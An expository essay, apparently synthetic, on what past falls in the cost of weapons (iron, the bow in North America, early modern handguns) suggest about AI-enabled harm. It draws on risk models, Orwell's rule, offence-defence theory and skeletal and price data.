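# What past collapses in the cost of weapons predict about AI-enabled harm

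## How a weapon becomes cheap and what that could change

A cost collapse is a large fall, within a few generations, in the money, skill or organisation needed to cause a given amount of harm. Iron blades, the handgun, dynamite, the assault rifle and the small drone are the usual candidates, and artificial intelligence may be the next. Suppose a teenager who could never have broken into a hospital's computers can now do it with a chatbot's help. Do the earlier cases help predict how many more hospitals will lose their records, how governments will respond, and how long hospitals will take to improve their defences?

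One reason to study past weapons is that little data exists on harm traceable to AI systems, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) notes. The paper sets out a method for quantifying AI risks that fills this gap with structured guesses from experts. The outcomes of old weapons are known, but interpreting them correctly takes some care, starting with what "cheap" means.

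### Four costs

An attacker needs materials, which they can usually buy, the skill to make or use the weapon, and the organisation to find helpers, divide the work and keep it secret. They also risk dying or going to prison.

The price of a weapon can fall while the other obstacles to using it remain. Suppose a shop cuts the price of a set of lock picks from $100 to $5. A beginner still needs weeks of practice to learn to feel the pins move. This skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and which written instructions do not fully convey. An ambitious burglar also still needs a lookout and someone to buy the stolen goods, and faces the same prison sentence. If the $100 price was not what deterred people, the burglary rate may not change at all. A patient tutor who could teach the feel of the pins might increase burglary far more than the discount would, even if the picks still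 cost $100.

For some weapons, nearly all the difficulty is in getting the materials. An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. That makes them a chokepoint, a scarce input or supplier that a technology depends on and through which governments can control it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined that physics had no such chokepoint and a nuclear bomb could be made from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government could ban glass, but shards would still lie all over the landscape.

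### From cheapness to harm

Risk analysts usually get from attacks to harm by multiplication. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply the yearly number of attempts by the chance that each succeeds and the harm each success does. It helps to split the attempts into two parts, wanting to attack and being able to:

*expected harm = people willing to attack × share who can obtain the means × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success*

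This version assumes one attempt per person. Murray and colleagues add a term for the number of attempts per attacker, which hardly matters for a suicide bomber but matters a great deal for a fraudster who can email many people.

Every figure in the following table is invented.

| Situation | Willing | Can obtain the means | Success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
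| Before the cost collapse | 1,000 | 1% | 20% | 5 | 10 |
| Access becomes ten times as common | 1,000 | 10% | 20% | 5 | 100 |
| Defences then halve the success rate | 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 5 | 50 |
| A rarer, far deadlier weapon | 1,000 | 1% | 0.2% | 5,000 | 100 |

Halving the attackers' success rate is an achievement, but deaths are still five times what they were. To get back to ten deaths, the defenders would have to cut the success rate to 2%.

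An attack often succeeds only if every stage of it does. An intruder in a computer network, for example, has to get through each stage, so Anterola and colleagues multiply the stages' probabilities of success. An attack with three easy stages, each with a 90% chance of success, and one hard stage with a 5% chance would work about 3.6% of the time. A tool that made all three easy stages certain would raise this only to 5%, while a tool that raised the hard stage to 50% would raise it to about 36%. So a weapon can become much easier to use in most respects with little change in the danger, and then one further improvement can increase the danger a great deal.

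The terms also affect one another. Making a weapon easier to get may increase the number of people willing to attack, because some people were put off only by the effort. Bostrom adds that a spectacular attack gives other people the idea. But people who have just gained access may be less skilled than those who already had it, which would lower the average success rate. If the intended victims buy the weapon too, attacking becomes more dangerous and some people will decide against it. Multiplying the new number of people with access by last year's share of willing attackers therefore gives only a first guess.

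The last row of the table concerns the ceiling of harm, the most damage that one successful attack can do. In that row, access is as rare as before the collapse and 499 in 500 attempts fail, yet expected deaths match those of the cheap weapon. Bostrom compares two scenarios in which five semi-skilled people can produce a weapon with a year's work. If the weapon is one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive in a world where such teams exist. If it is a germ that can kill billions from a single release, civilisation probably would not last more than a few years. A high ceiling also makes the past a poor guide to the risk. With the invented figures in the last row, about 49 periods in 50 would pass without a death, so people could learn almost nothing from a quiet decade or two.

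### Orwell's rule

In *You and the Atom Bomb*, an essay for the British weekly *Tribune* in October 1945, George Orwell asked how hard the bomb was to make, a question he thought the newspapers had neglected. It mattered to him because he believed that, as a general rule, despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon of an age is costly or hard to build, while "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple.

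Orwell therefore classed tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. The flintlock musket worked fairly well and almost anyone could make it, and he believed this combination made the American and French revolutions possible. The breech-loading rifle was more complicated, but scores of countries could make it and smugglers could move it, so Boers, Bulgars, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight back. He allowed for exceptions, and there are many among the historical cases.

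He also wrote that a simple weapon "gives claws to the weak" only "so long as there is no answer to it".

The rule implies that a collapse in the cost of weapons should weaken governments relative to their subjects and great powers relative to small states.

The weak keep the advantage a cheap weapon gives them only during the adaptation lag, the time between the spread of a new means of attack and the arrival of an effective defence against it. Orwell did not discuss who can afford that defence, but his logic makes the question important. If the defence is as cheap as a door lock, everyone can have it and things settle down. If it takes a fortress or a large secret police, only a rich government can buy it, and the cheap weapon may end up concentrating power.

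Orwell's rule doesn't clearly predict whether cheaper weapons lead to more violence. If more people are able to rebel, there should be more rebellions, but a ruler who fears an armed population might give it less cause to rebel. Orwell thought that if the atomic bomb had been as easy to make as a bicycle or an alarm clock, the result might have been barbarism or the end of the centralised police state. He thought the expensive bomb that was actually built would probably end large wars and help to prop up tyrannies. People could therefore judge the same case in opposite ways, depending on whether they count only deaths or only liberties. A narrower version of the rule, which evidence could refute, is that revolts succeed more often after a datable fall in a weapon's cost, until a defence spreads.

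If the sociologist Charles Tilly was right about how European states formed, a frightening new weapon can instead leave the state stronger, because it gives rulers a reason to tax and organise. In his account, as described in Hanson and Sigman's *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (2021), the need to protect and conquer territory drove rulers to raise revenue and build armies.

Choosing between Orwell and Tilly requires looking at state capacity, a government's ability to tax, police and enforce its rules across its territory. Hanson and Sigman divide it into the abilities to extract revenue, coerce people and administer policy. They expect these abilities to support one another, but a government could plausibly lose control of remote areas for a while even as its tax office grows. They also warn against confusing a government that chooses not to use its power with one that has none. Their yearly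 estimates start in 1960, so historians studying muskets and dynamite have to rely on rougher evidence, such as tax receipts and the size of police forces.

### Attackers against defenders

Orwell's "answer" is related to a more technical idea, the offence-defence balance, which compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to prevent it. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) quotes a standard illustration. If a state needs $3 million of forces to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1. If a cost collapse let the attacker do the same for $300,000, the balance would become 3:10.

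Garfinkel and Dafoe think a single ratio leaves out too much, because it implies that nothing changes when both sides double their spending. For example, a wall along half of a border is nearly useless because invaders can go around it, so extending it along the whole border much more than doubles its value. In their models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws, when both sides spend more, the attacker benefits at first, and the defender benefits once it has covered nearly every gap.

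Defenders can usually get cheap tools too. Software that finds security flaws is useful both to the people who patch them and to the people who exploit them, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. But defenders have to spend money to benefit, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations with outdated security, notes. If they spend nothing, an attacker who invests even a little will beat them, whatever theory predicts for the long run.

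Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, argued that critics had exaggerated the difficulty of measuring the balance. But they defined it narrowly, as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory relative to the cost of the defender's forces. The balance is harder to measure for computer attacks. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, found writers using the term for spending, damage, vulnerability and the stability of relations between rivals. He also reports that cost estimates for offensive cyber operations vary by a factor of a million. Given such varied definitions and estimates, a historical case can be expected to show little more than the direction in which the balance moved.

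### What makes a case count as evidence

A case is useful evidence if a historian can date the fall in the weapon's cost, count violence the same way before and after it, and identify a similar place that the cheap weapon did not reach.

If we don't know when the weapon arrived, we can't tell whether violence was already rising. Without a consistent count, better record-keeping can look like a rise in crime. This error could be large for cybercrime. Anterola and colleagues compare the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 with an estimate of roughly $500 billion a year worldwide. If victims became more willing to report losses, the official figure could soar without any increase in crime. And without the comparison place, we could mistakenly blame the weapon for the effects of something else happening at the time, such as a famine or a collapsing dynasty.

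With AI, researchers can build the comparison into an experiment. They measure uplift, the extra ability to do harm that a person gains from a tool, compared with what they could do without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want the group without AI to keep its search engines and manuals, since otherwise the AI gets credit for what the web already offered. They divide performance with AI by performance without it. A result of 1 means no uplift and 5 means a fivefold gain. If unaided people cannot do the task at all, the ratio is infinite, and they treat that as a warning flag. (In a small trial, a score of zero in the unaided group may just be bad luck.)

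Even a well-measured ratio covers only some of the factors that determine harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes uplift in the chance that an attack succeeds, in the number of attacks, and in the size and defenses of the victims an attacker can take on. A trial with volunteers can't measure how many people outside the trial want to attack.

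Historical cases also tend to become famous because something dramatic happened, so places where muskets arrived and little changed get less attention. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990) showed how choosing cases by their outcome can mislead. Theda Skocpol had studied the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions and concluded that foreign military threats helped to set them off. Geddes turned to Latin American countries whose social structure fitted Skocpol's theory, and looked for revolutions within twenty years of a lost war that had brought invasion or loss of territory. She found seven such defeats with no revolution after them and one, Bolivia's in 1935, that was followed by a revolution in 1952. The Mexican and Nicaraguan revolutions happened without any such defeat. Geddes did not claim to have refuted Skocpol, but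 her findings suggested that three famous revolutions were weak evidence for the theory.

The choice of end date can mislead in the same way. Geddes gives the example of the economist Albert Hirschman, who suggested that Chile would learn to control its inflation. His figures stopped in 1961, after two unusually calm years, and later inflation did not bear out his optimism. A history of a bombing campaign that stops in its worst year errs toward pessimism for the same reason.

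This bias can also understate the effect of cheap weapons, so marking every estimate down would not correct it. Collier and Mahoney (1996) show this in *Insights and Pitfalls* with made-up data. The outcome rises by 0.77 for each unit of the cause across all cases, but by only 0.18 among the cases with high outcomes, many of which scored high partly because of some other cause. A historian who compares only bloody episodes could likewise decide that weapons hardly matter, since every one of them also had a famine or a feud behind it. A fair sample has to be chosen by where the cheap weapon went, including places that stayed peaceful, and it has to count the waves of attacks that people feared but that never came.

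## Iron weapons and the bow in the archaeological record

### Iron and the fall of the palaces

Bronze is copper mixed with roughly a tenth part of tin. Tin came from a few distant deposits, so anyone who wanted bronze swords in quantity needed long-distance trade. A merchant ship that sank off Uluburun, on the south coast of Turkey, in the late fourteenth century BC carried about ten tonnes of copper and one tonne of tin. Kings whose palaces organised this trade could restrict the supply of bronze.

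Iron ore is found in most regions, so iron lowered the cost of materials for weapons long before it reduced the skill needed to make good ones. Near Eastern furnaces did not get hot enough to melt iron, so smiths had to hammer the slag out of a spongy lump, and the plain iron they got was no harder than good bronze. To make a better blade, a smith had to work carbon into the metal and cool it at the right speed, which took years of practice.

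The archaeologist V. Gordon Childe argued in *What Happened in History* (1942) that cheap iron democratised farming, industry and war. When weapons were made of bronze, rulers and nobles could keep the best ones for themselves. The old kingdoms lost that advantage once a peasant could afford an iron axe and a hill tribe could forge its own spearheads. Orwell's essay proposed nearly the same rule three years later.

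Iron weapons spread too late to have brought down the Bronze Age kingdoms. Within about fifty years of 1200 BC, the palaces at Mycenae and Pylos in Greece burned, the Hittites lost their capital in Anatolia, and the Syrian port of Ugarit fell. Iron weapons were still rare in the twelfth century BC and became common only in the eleventh and tenth, so whoever burned the palaces mostly carried bronze.

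In *The End of the Bronze Age* (1993), the historian Robert Drews proposed that new tactics, rather than iron, brought down the Bronze Age kingdoms. The kingdoms relied on archers in chariots, and each chariot needed trained horses, a driver and a workshop to maintain it. Drews thought that raiders on foot, with javelins and a new type of long slashing sword, had learned to swarm the chariots and bring down the horses. If he was right, this was a kind of cost collapse, because a man with a javelin is far cheaper than a chariot, but it did not depend on iron. His evidence is thin. It rests heavily on Egyptian reliefs and the swords themselves, and Assyrian kings were still using chariots centuries later.

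The collapse may have helped make iron common. Anthony Snodgrass, an archaeologist of early Greece, suggested that the tin trade failed when the palaces fell, so smiths turned to iron, which they could find locally. Other archaeologists doubt that bronze was scarce. Either way, a historian who knew only that iron and the collapse came close together could easily get the causation backwards.

### Iron, horses and larger states

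States grew in the centuries after 1000 BC, once cheap iron had spread. If it had armed the common people against their rulers, as Childe argued, we would expect states to have become smaller or weaker. The political scientist Rein Taagepera estimated in the 1970s that Egypt at its Bronze Age height covered about one million square kilometres, and that the Persian Empire of about 500 BC covered 5.5 million. Rulers could also collect cheap iron in bulk. In the 1850s the French excavator Victor Place found about 160 tonnes of it in a storeroom at the palace of the Assyrian king Sargon II.

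Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013) tested the link between weapons and large states in *War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies*. They simulated Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BC to AD 1500 as a grid of farming communities that fought and absorbed one another. Horse-based military technology spread across the grid and made wars more intense, which favoured groups with the hard-to-maintain institutions that hold a large society together. The simulation explained 65% of the variation in where and when large states appeared in history. A version without the spread of military technology explained only 16%.

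In *Disentangling the Evolutionary Drivers of Social Complexity*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) tested 17 possible causes of growing complexity in more than 100,000 combinations. Their data came from Seshat, a databank that codes the features of past societies from historical records. The best-supported combination was productive farming and new military technology, above all iron weapons and cavalry.

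Turchin's team studied nearly 10,000 years of data on military technology. According to Scimex's *Rise of the War Machines*, a press summary of the study, contact and conflict between distant societies affected how weapons developed more than the size of a state or how elaborately it was organised, as did the adoption of iron and cavalry. The researchers were surprised that size and organisation made little difference. In The Conversation's *The horse bit and bridle kicked off ancient empires*, the team argues that competition and exchange between societies drove the growth of both weapons and states.

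This fits Tilly's account of war-making states better than Childe's account of peasants with axes. But the studies measure only whether a society had iron weapons, not their price or who held them, so a king's guard with iron swords would count as much as an armed peasantry. Iron and cavalry also spread in the same millennium, and warhorses were never cheap, so the large states may owe more to cavalry than to cheap iron. Because neighbours copied each other's weapons and institutions, the databank contains fewer independent cases than societies.

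### When the bow reached western North America

Archaeologists can date the bow's arrival in North America more directly because some of the weapons survive. Before the bow, hunters there used the spear-thrower, or atlatl, a stick that lengthens the arm and flings a light spear called a dart.

Buchanan, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rapid adoption of bow technology across western North America ∼1,400 years ago* that the bow took more effort to make and maintain than the atlatl. It also couldn't launch as large a tip, worked less well in some weather, and required both hands, so the archer couldn't hold a shield.

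The bow took less skill to use than the atlatl. *Sedentism, Social Change, Warfare, and the Bow in the Ancient Pueblo Southwest* (Reed and Geib, 2013) describes Geib's demonstrations to schoolchildren, in which most beginners struggled with the atlatl, sometimes even after repeated instruction, while most could hit a target with a bow after a few shots. The bow probably also reduced the risk to the attacker. Someone throwing a dart with an atlatl needs a metre or two of clear space and a step or two forward, but an archer can shoot from a crouch, or from inside a small room through a slit in the wall.

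Wood and sinew usually rot, so archaeologists have mostly had to guess the weapon from the size of its stone tip. Arrow tips are generally smaller than dart tips, but a dart tip shrinks each time its owner resharpens it. Reed and Geib show three worn dart points from Utah that a standard test, based on shoulder width, would misclassify as arrowheads. Mistaking dart points for arrowheads makes the bow look older than it is.

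Buchanan and colleagues avoided the problem by using only weapons with enough surviving wood or other organic material to identify them. They compiled 140 radiocarbon dates from 136 weapons, of which 86 were atlatls or darts and 50 were bows or arrows. The northern finds came from melting ice in Alaska, the Yukon and nearby areas. Most of the southern finds came from dry caves and rock shelters, ranging from southern British Columbia to northern Mexico.

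The oldest surviving bow is unlikely to be the first one made, so the researchers estimated when bows first appeared in each region from the spacing of its ten oldest finds. The further apart in time those finds are, the older the first bow probably was compared with the oldest survivor. The researchers repeated the calculation 1,000 times to allow for errors in the dates, and the estimates averaged 1,430 years ago in the north and 1,396 in the south, or roughly AD 520 and 550.

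The bow replaced the atlatl almost at once in the south, but people in the north used both weapons for about a thousand years, far longer than the 174 years an earlier study of the northern ice finds estimated. Buchanan and colleagues suggest that northern hunters kept both because a failed hunt could be fatal in a harsh climate, and each weapon may have suited different seasons or prey.

These dates conflict with the archaeologist John Blitz's 1988 model, in which the bow entered the far north by about 5,000 years ago, crossed the Great Basin between 1,800 and 1,500 years ago, and reached the Southwest by 1,400 years ago. The new estimate matches his date for the Southwest but puts the bow's arrival in the north some 3,600 years later, which rules out a slow spread southward. Buchanan and colleagues think a single invention followed by rapid copying is the most likely explanation, though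 they can't yet identify where it started.

"Rapid" here can still mean centuries. The southern estimate is based on 17 bows and arrows and ranges from about AD 130 to 930. Reed and Geib report unmistakably tiny arrow points in southern Utah from around AD 200 to 300, within that range. *Sociopolitical Effects of Bow and Arrow Technology in Prehistoric Coastal California* (Kennett, Lambert and colleagues, 2013) dates the bow's spread across California to between about AD 250 and 1200. The evidence about violence comes from particular valleys, and we can't infer when the bow reached each one from the date of the first bow in half a continent.

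### Wounds before and after the bow

The largest set of skeletons comes from central California, where archaeologists place the bow's arrival at about AD 1000 to 1200. *Violence among foragers* (Schwitalla, Jones and colleagues, 2014) draws on records of 16,820 burials from 329 sites. Its count of projectile and blade wounds covers the 6,278 skeletons that were at least 70% complete. A wound was counted if a stone point was lodged in the bone or a sharp object had clearly cut or pierced it.

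| Period | Skeletons examined | Men wounded | Women wounded | All wounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3050–500 BC | 634 | 6.6% | 2.0% | 6.2% |
| 500 BC–AD 420 | 1,262 | 11.9% | 3.2% | 7.1% |
| AD 420–1010 | 1,739 | 9.2% | 6.0% | 7.4% |
| AD 1010–1390 | 1,545 | 11.0% | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| AD 1390–1720 | 779 | 13.0% | 3.0% | 7.4% |
| AD 1720–1899 | 319 | 15.6% | 6.2% | 9.7% |

*The last column includes skeletons of unknown sex.*

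The overall rate of wounds hardly changed when the bow arrived. It rose only after 1720, which Schwitalla and colleagues attribute to disruption from Europeans that reached the region before their settlements did, and even that rise could be chance. The evidence for an effect of the bow comes from men, whose rate rose in each period after AD 1010. Schwitalla and colleagues call the link between the bow and violence strong, but their table doesn't justify that description. In the two periods from 1010 to 1720 combined, 11.7% of men were wounded, compared with 9.2% in the period before, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. Women's wounds became rarer over the same years, and nearly 12% of men had wounds long before anyone in the region had a bow.

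Regional differences offer some further support. The researchers think the bow entered from the east, over the Sierra Nevada, and the share of men with wounds rose most there, from 10.9% before AD 1010 to 24.3% after it. Around San Francisco Bay, at the far end of the route, the share rose only from 7.9% to 9.5%. But the later Sierra figure is based on just 37 men, nine of them wounded, and the later period includes the years of European disruption.

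Drought is the main rival to the bow as an explanation for the rise in violence. Severe droughts struck California during the same medieval centuries in which the bow arrived. Farther south, around the Santa Barbara Channel, projectile wounds peaked between AD 580 and 1380, at 21.9% of men and 10.7% of women, then declined after the droughts even though people still had bows. According to Schwitalla and colleagues, Kennett and colleagues argue that the bow did not immediately increase violence in that area, and that bow wounds became common only when the climate became unstable. In central California, however, men's wounds kept rising after the droughts ended, which somewhat supports the bow as the explanation.

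In *Resource scarcity drives lethal aggression among prehistoric hunter-gatherers in central California* (2016), Allen, Bettinger and colleagues compared places to test whether scarcity led to violence. They grouped 3,939 burials from 127 sites, all from the last 1,500 years of prehistory, by the territories of 19 peoples. Sharp wounds were more common where the land produced less plant growth, and productivity alone explained about 30% of the variation. Political complexity made no significant difference once they controlled for productivity. The study uses the same database as Schwitalla's and shares three of its authors, so it isn't an independent check on the skeletal data. It also can't test the bow's effect, because it doesn't compare the years before and after the bow arrived.

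Scarcity does not always predict violence. *Subsistence strategy mediates ecological drivers of human violence* (McCool, Vernon and colleagues, 2022) found that foragers killed and injured one another most in productive, uniform environments. *Drought, Population Pressure, and Inequality Drive Intergroup Conflict* (McCool, Vernon and colleagues, 2025) used how defensible people's homes were as a sign of conflict among maize farmers in southeastern Utah. Conflict peaked in warm, dry periods when people lived close together and wealth was most unequal. The effect of a drought on violence could therefore depend on how people fed themselves.

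Skeletons are also an incomplete record of violence. An arrow through the belly can kill without touching bone. Light arrows and heavier darts may hit bone at different rates, so the share of skeletons with wounds could change even if the number of people shot did not. A raider who died far from home may not have been buried in the village cemetery. The category also includes knife wounds, which may account for part of any trend.

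The time periods are also coarse. If the bow reached central California in AD 1200, about half of the 1010–1390 row comes before it. A thirty-year burst of killing that ended when people learned to build better defences would not be visible in a period of nearly four centuries, so we can't tell from the record whether there was a short adaptation lag.

### Lake Titicaca and the Chilean coast

A study of the Lake Titicaca basin in the Andes seems to show a society adopting the bow peacefully. Luis Flores-Blanco and colleagues measured 1,179 stone points made over some 10,000 years, according to the UC Davis release *Rise of Archery in Andes Mountains Dated to 5,000 Years Ago*. The points became much smaller about 5,000 years ago, which the team interpreted as a shift toward the bow, though people also kept the spear-thrower. Around the same time, settlements became fewer and larger, and non-local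 stone reached the basin through trade. The inhabitants showed no signs of social violence.

This evidence that the bow did not increase violence is weaker than it looks. The team inferred the weapon from the size of its tips, the method that Reed and Geib warn about, and their date for the bow is some 2,000 years earlier than previous estimates. They measured violence by skull injuries, which clubs and sling stones cause, but arrows often hit the chest or belly. If people had switched from clubs to bows, skull injuries could have fallen while killings rose.

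The coast of northern Chile was much less peaceful in the same era. *Evidence of use of the bow and arrow in warfare* cites a study of 144 people of the Chinchorro culture, which found that a third of the adults had fractures at the front of the skull, and that men had them three times as often as women. Chinchorro graves also contain bows, but the fractures probably came from slings and similar weapons, so even here the violence can't clearly be attributed to the bow.

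A longer record from the Atacama Desert coast suggests that violence did not follow the bow closely. In *Violence in fishing, hunting, and gathering societies of the Atacama Desert coast* (2023), Standen, Santoro and colleagues examined 288 adult skeletons spanning 10,000 years. According to Popular Archaeology's *Long-term history of violence in hunter-gatherer societies uncovered in the Atacama Desert*, the rate of violence stayed surprisingly steady, but lethal violence rose from about 1000 BC. That is some 2,000 years after the date proposed for the bow at Titicaca.

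### Did the bow make larger societies possible?

A cheap weapon might change a society through the threat of its use, even if it wounds few people. The biologists Paul Bingham and Joanne Souza built the social coercion hypothesis on this idea. *Social Complexity and the Bow in the Prehistoric North American Record* (Bingham, Souza and Blitz, 2013) applied the hypothesis to the rise of large societies across the continent.

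The theory's premise is that people who are not relatives have conflicting interests. In any joint project, such as a shared grain store, somebody can gain by taking without contributing. The others can threaten to punish or expel the cheat, but confronting an armed man is dangerous, and each would rather let a neighbour do it. A group can therefore grow only as far as its members can police one another at acceptable risk.

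Projectile weapons lower the risk of this policing because many people can attack one person at once from a distance. Suppose 100 people shoot at ten. Each of the ten faces ten times as much fire as in a duel, so the fight ends about ten times sooner. The ten can also aim at only a tenth of their attackers at any moment. Each attacker's risk is therefore a tenth of a tenth, or one hundredth, of the risk in a duel. Against a lone cheat, it falls to one ten-thousandth. Bingham and colleagues take this "square law" from Lanchester's mathematics of artillery duels. They estimate that the bow reaches two to three times as far as the atlatl, which lets more people join in, and they predict that the largest workable group will grow roughly threefold.

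War could also explain why societies grew after the bow arrived. If the bow made attacks more frequent or more dangerous, people might have gathered in larger groups for protection. Bingham and colleagues use the order of events to distinguish this explanation from coercion. If war caused the growth, violence should rise before or together with the size of societies, whereas if coercion caused it, societies should grow first and war should follow once people have filled the available land.

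In the Pueblo Southwest, events seem to have followed the order that the coercion theory predicts. Reed and Geib note two massacres there before the bow arrived and none in the first few centuries afterward. Signs of warfare return only after about AD 650 or 700, when people had already taken up a more settled life with beans, pottery and large pithouses. At Sacred Ridge in Colorado, attackers then killed at least 35 people at one time. Kennett and colleagues concluded that inequality, which emerged on the California coast between AD 900 and 1300, required both coercion within groups and war between them.

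The revised dates both help and hurt the theory. They help by shortening an awkward gap. On Blitz's old timeline, northerners had the bow for thousands of years before large societies appeared anywhere on the continent. The new dates put the bow's arrival around AD 550, only a few centuries before the big settlements of AD 900 to 1100.

In the Southwest, though, a later date for the bow is a problem, because the theory depends on the bow arriving before the shift to village life. Reed and Geib placed the bow's first use there between AD 100 and 400, and the shift at about AD 400 to 525. If the average of the new estimates is right, the shift was under way before the bow arrived, but the wide error range allows either order. Buildings with tree-ring dates of AD 470 to 520 contained pieces of bows and arrows, so the bow can't have come much later than the villages.

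The predicted increase in size is also too small. Before the bow, people in the eastern woodlands lived in settlements of one to a few families. The largest towns of the later Mississippian culture may have held 10,000 people. Even if the earlier settlements had held 100, that would be a hundredfold increase, while the theory predicts about a threefold one. Settlement size isn't quite the same as the number of people who can police each other, but something else, probably intensive maize farming, must have caused much of the growth. Archaeology Magazine's *How Bow & Arrow Technology Changed the World* (2013) reports that a review by Blitz and Eric Porth supported the coercion hypothesis in this region. Buchanan and colleagues' dates come only from the west, so they don't test the hypothesis in the eastern woodlands.

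Early bows elsewhere in the world are a difficulty for the theory. Buchanan and colleagues cite evidence of bows in southern Africa and France from more than 50,000 years ago, tens of thousands of years before anyone there lived in towns. Bingham and colleagues answer that only an advanced form of the bow leads to larger societies, and only where people can produce enough food to support them. Both conditions are reasonable, but they make the theory hard to refute, because any society that stayed small can be said to have had the wrong bow or too little food.

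Skeletal remains do little to settle the question. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish violence within a group from violence between groups, or an attacker from a defender. A thief shot by his neighbours may have the same injuries as a villager shot by raiders, and successful threats leave no skeletal evidence.

Comparing regions would be a better test, but the new dates weaken it. If the bow had spread south over thousands of years, archaeologists could have checked whether societies grew each time it reached a new region. Because it arrived nearly simultaneously, anything else that changed across the continent in those centuries could explain the growth equally well. The societies that Bingham and colleagues emphasise are also ones that became large, which is the kind of selection Geddes warned about. The far north is a counterexample, since people there got the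 bow about as early as southerners did, kept their darts for another thousand years, and built nothing like the Mississippian towns. Bingham and colleagues could reply that the Yukon couldn't have fed such a town, and they would probably be right, but then food explains much of the difference.

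## Handguns in Europe, 1400 to 1800

Europeans recorded gun prices and kept court records of killings, so historians have numbers for handguns that don't exist for iron swords or bows. For this period, "handgun" means any firearm one person can carry, from a long musket to a pistol. Catherine Fletcher writes in *The long history of debates about gun control* that handguns probably first decided a battle in 1503, at Cerignola in southern Italy.

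### How much cheaper guns became

A fall in the price of guns does not prove that gunmakers got better at their work, because iron or wages may have become cheaper too. The economic historian Philip Hoffman (2011), in *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence*, dealt with this by comparing the price of a gun with the cost of what went into it. He assumed that skilled labour made up half the cost of a musket or pistol, and that capital (tools and workshops), iron and wood made up a sixth each. This gives an index:

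*index = price of gun ÷ (wage^1/2 × capital^1/6 × iron^1/6 × wood^1/6)*

If iron doubles in price and gunmakers pass on the extra cost, the index stays level. The index falls when gunmakers learn to make the same gun with less labour or material. Hoffman then estimated the average yearly fall.

The method works only if many small makers competed and newcomers could join the trade. Otherwise, a falling price might just mean that a monopolist was losing its power to set prices. Charles I gave English handgun makers a monopoly in 1631, but buyers could still import guns, and village blacksmiths could make the simpler ones.

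| Weapon | Period | Yearly fall relative to inputs | Final price relative to inputs (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt handguns | 1399–1431 | 3.0% | 38 |
| English pistols | 1556–1706 | 0.8% | 30 |
| English muskets | 1620–1678 | 0.6% | 71 |
| French muskets | 1475–1792 | 0.1% | 73 |

*The last column is worked out from the yearly rates.*

The price of English pistols fell by about 0.8% a year relative to wages and materials, so a pistol in 1706 cost about 30% of what it had in 1556 (0.992^150 ≈ 0.30). This was fast for its time, since productivity in most trades before the industrial revolution grew by 0.1% a year or less, but it was far slower than the fall in the price of AI. The Frankfurt guns, which looked like small cannons, got cheaper because metalworkers learned to cast them with less copper. This was risky, because early cannons often exploded and maimed their gunners.

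The French fall of 0.1% a year is too small to distinguish from no fall at all, given how much the prices vary. The English results rest on few prices. Hoffman checked them by comparing gun prices with the prices of spades, which also took wood, metal and skilled labour but whose manufacture changed little. Relative to spades, pistols became cheaper by 1.1% a year and muskets by 1.6%, but he had only 12 pistol prices and seven musket prices. A similar comparison of French muskets with nails showed a fall of 0.4% a year, which could again be chance.

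Hoffman also did not adjust the French figure for improvements in the guns. The older matchlock needed a smouldering cord to set off the powder, and a soldier had to keep the cord alight through some 32 steps of loading and firing. The flintlock, which replaced it in the late seventeenth century, made its own spark. A flintlock that cost as much as a matchlock therefore counts as no progress in the figure.

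His estimates of firepower include improvements that the prices don't reflect. Around 1600, a French soldier with a matchlock could fire about once a minute, and half the attempts misfired. Only two infantrymen in five had a gun, and the others carried pikes, so the average was 0.2 successful shots per infantryman per minute. By 1750 every infantryman had a flintlock and could fire three times a minute, with a third of the attempts misfiring, which raised the average to two. Most of this tenfold rise came from the ramrod and the paper cartridge, which made loading faster, and from the bayonet, which let musketeers do the pikemen's job. Better ignition contributed only about 13%. These are round numbers taken from a history of the French army, and they count shots fired rather than people hit.

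Fletcher thinks guns may have been cheaper than crossbows and certainly took less strength to use than longbows, according to *The Gun Debate Hasn't Changed in 500 Years*, a review of her 2026 book in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. She quotes a sixteenth-century critic who complained that "a pathetic little brat with a gun" could bring down a hero.

### Why cheap guns suited expensive armies

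European rulers raised more taxes and built larger armies as the musket spread. By Orwell's rule they should have lost power to their subjects, because he counted the musket among the democratic weapons. Hoffman explains the growth in taxes and armies as the result of a tournament between kings and princes, in which the winner took glory and the revenue of conquered land and the losers got nothing. The rulers of the larger states risked little personally if they lost, so they had strong reason to spend heavily. After each war the losers copied the winner's weapons, tactics and organisation, so armies were more effective at the start of the next war.

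The gun was a small part of the cost of a soldier, so this contest stayed expensive even as guns became cheaper. Hoffman's price data give a rough comparison for England in 1620–21, when a musket cost 76 grams of silver and a year's flour for one man, at 3,000 calories a day, would have cost about 330 grams. The musket would last for years, while the flour had to be bought again every year. If muskets had been 70% cheaper, the combined cost of a musket and a year's flour would have fallen by only 13%. Armies also needed money for pay, powder, cannon and fortresses. Even though a village could buy muskets, only a government with a tax system could keep 30,000 musketeers in the field for a summer.

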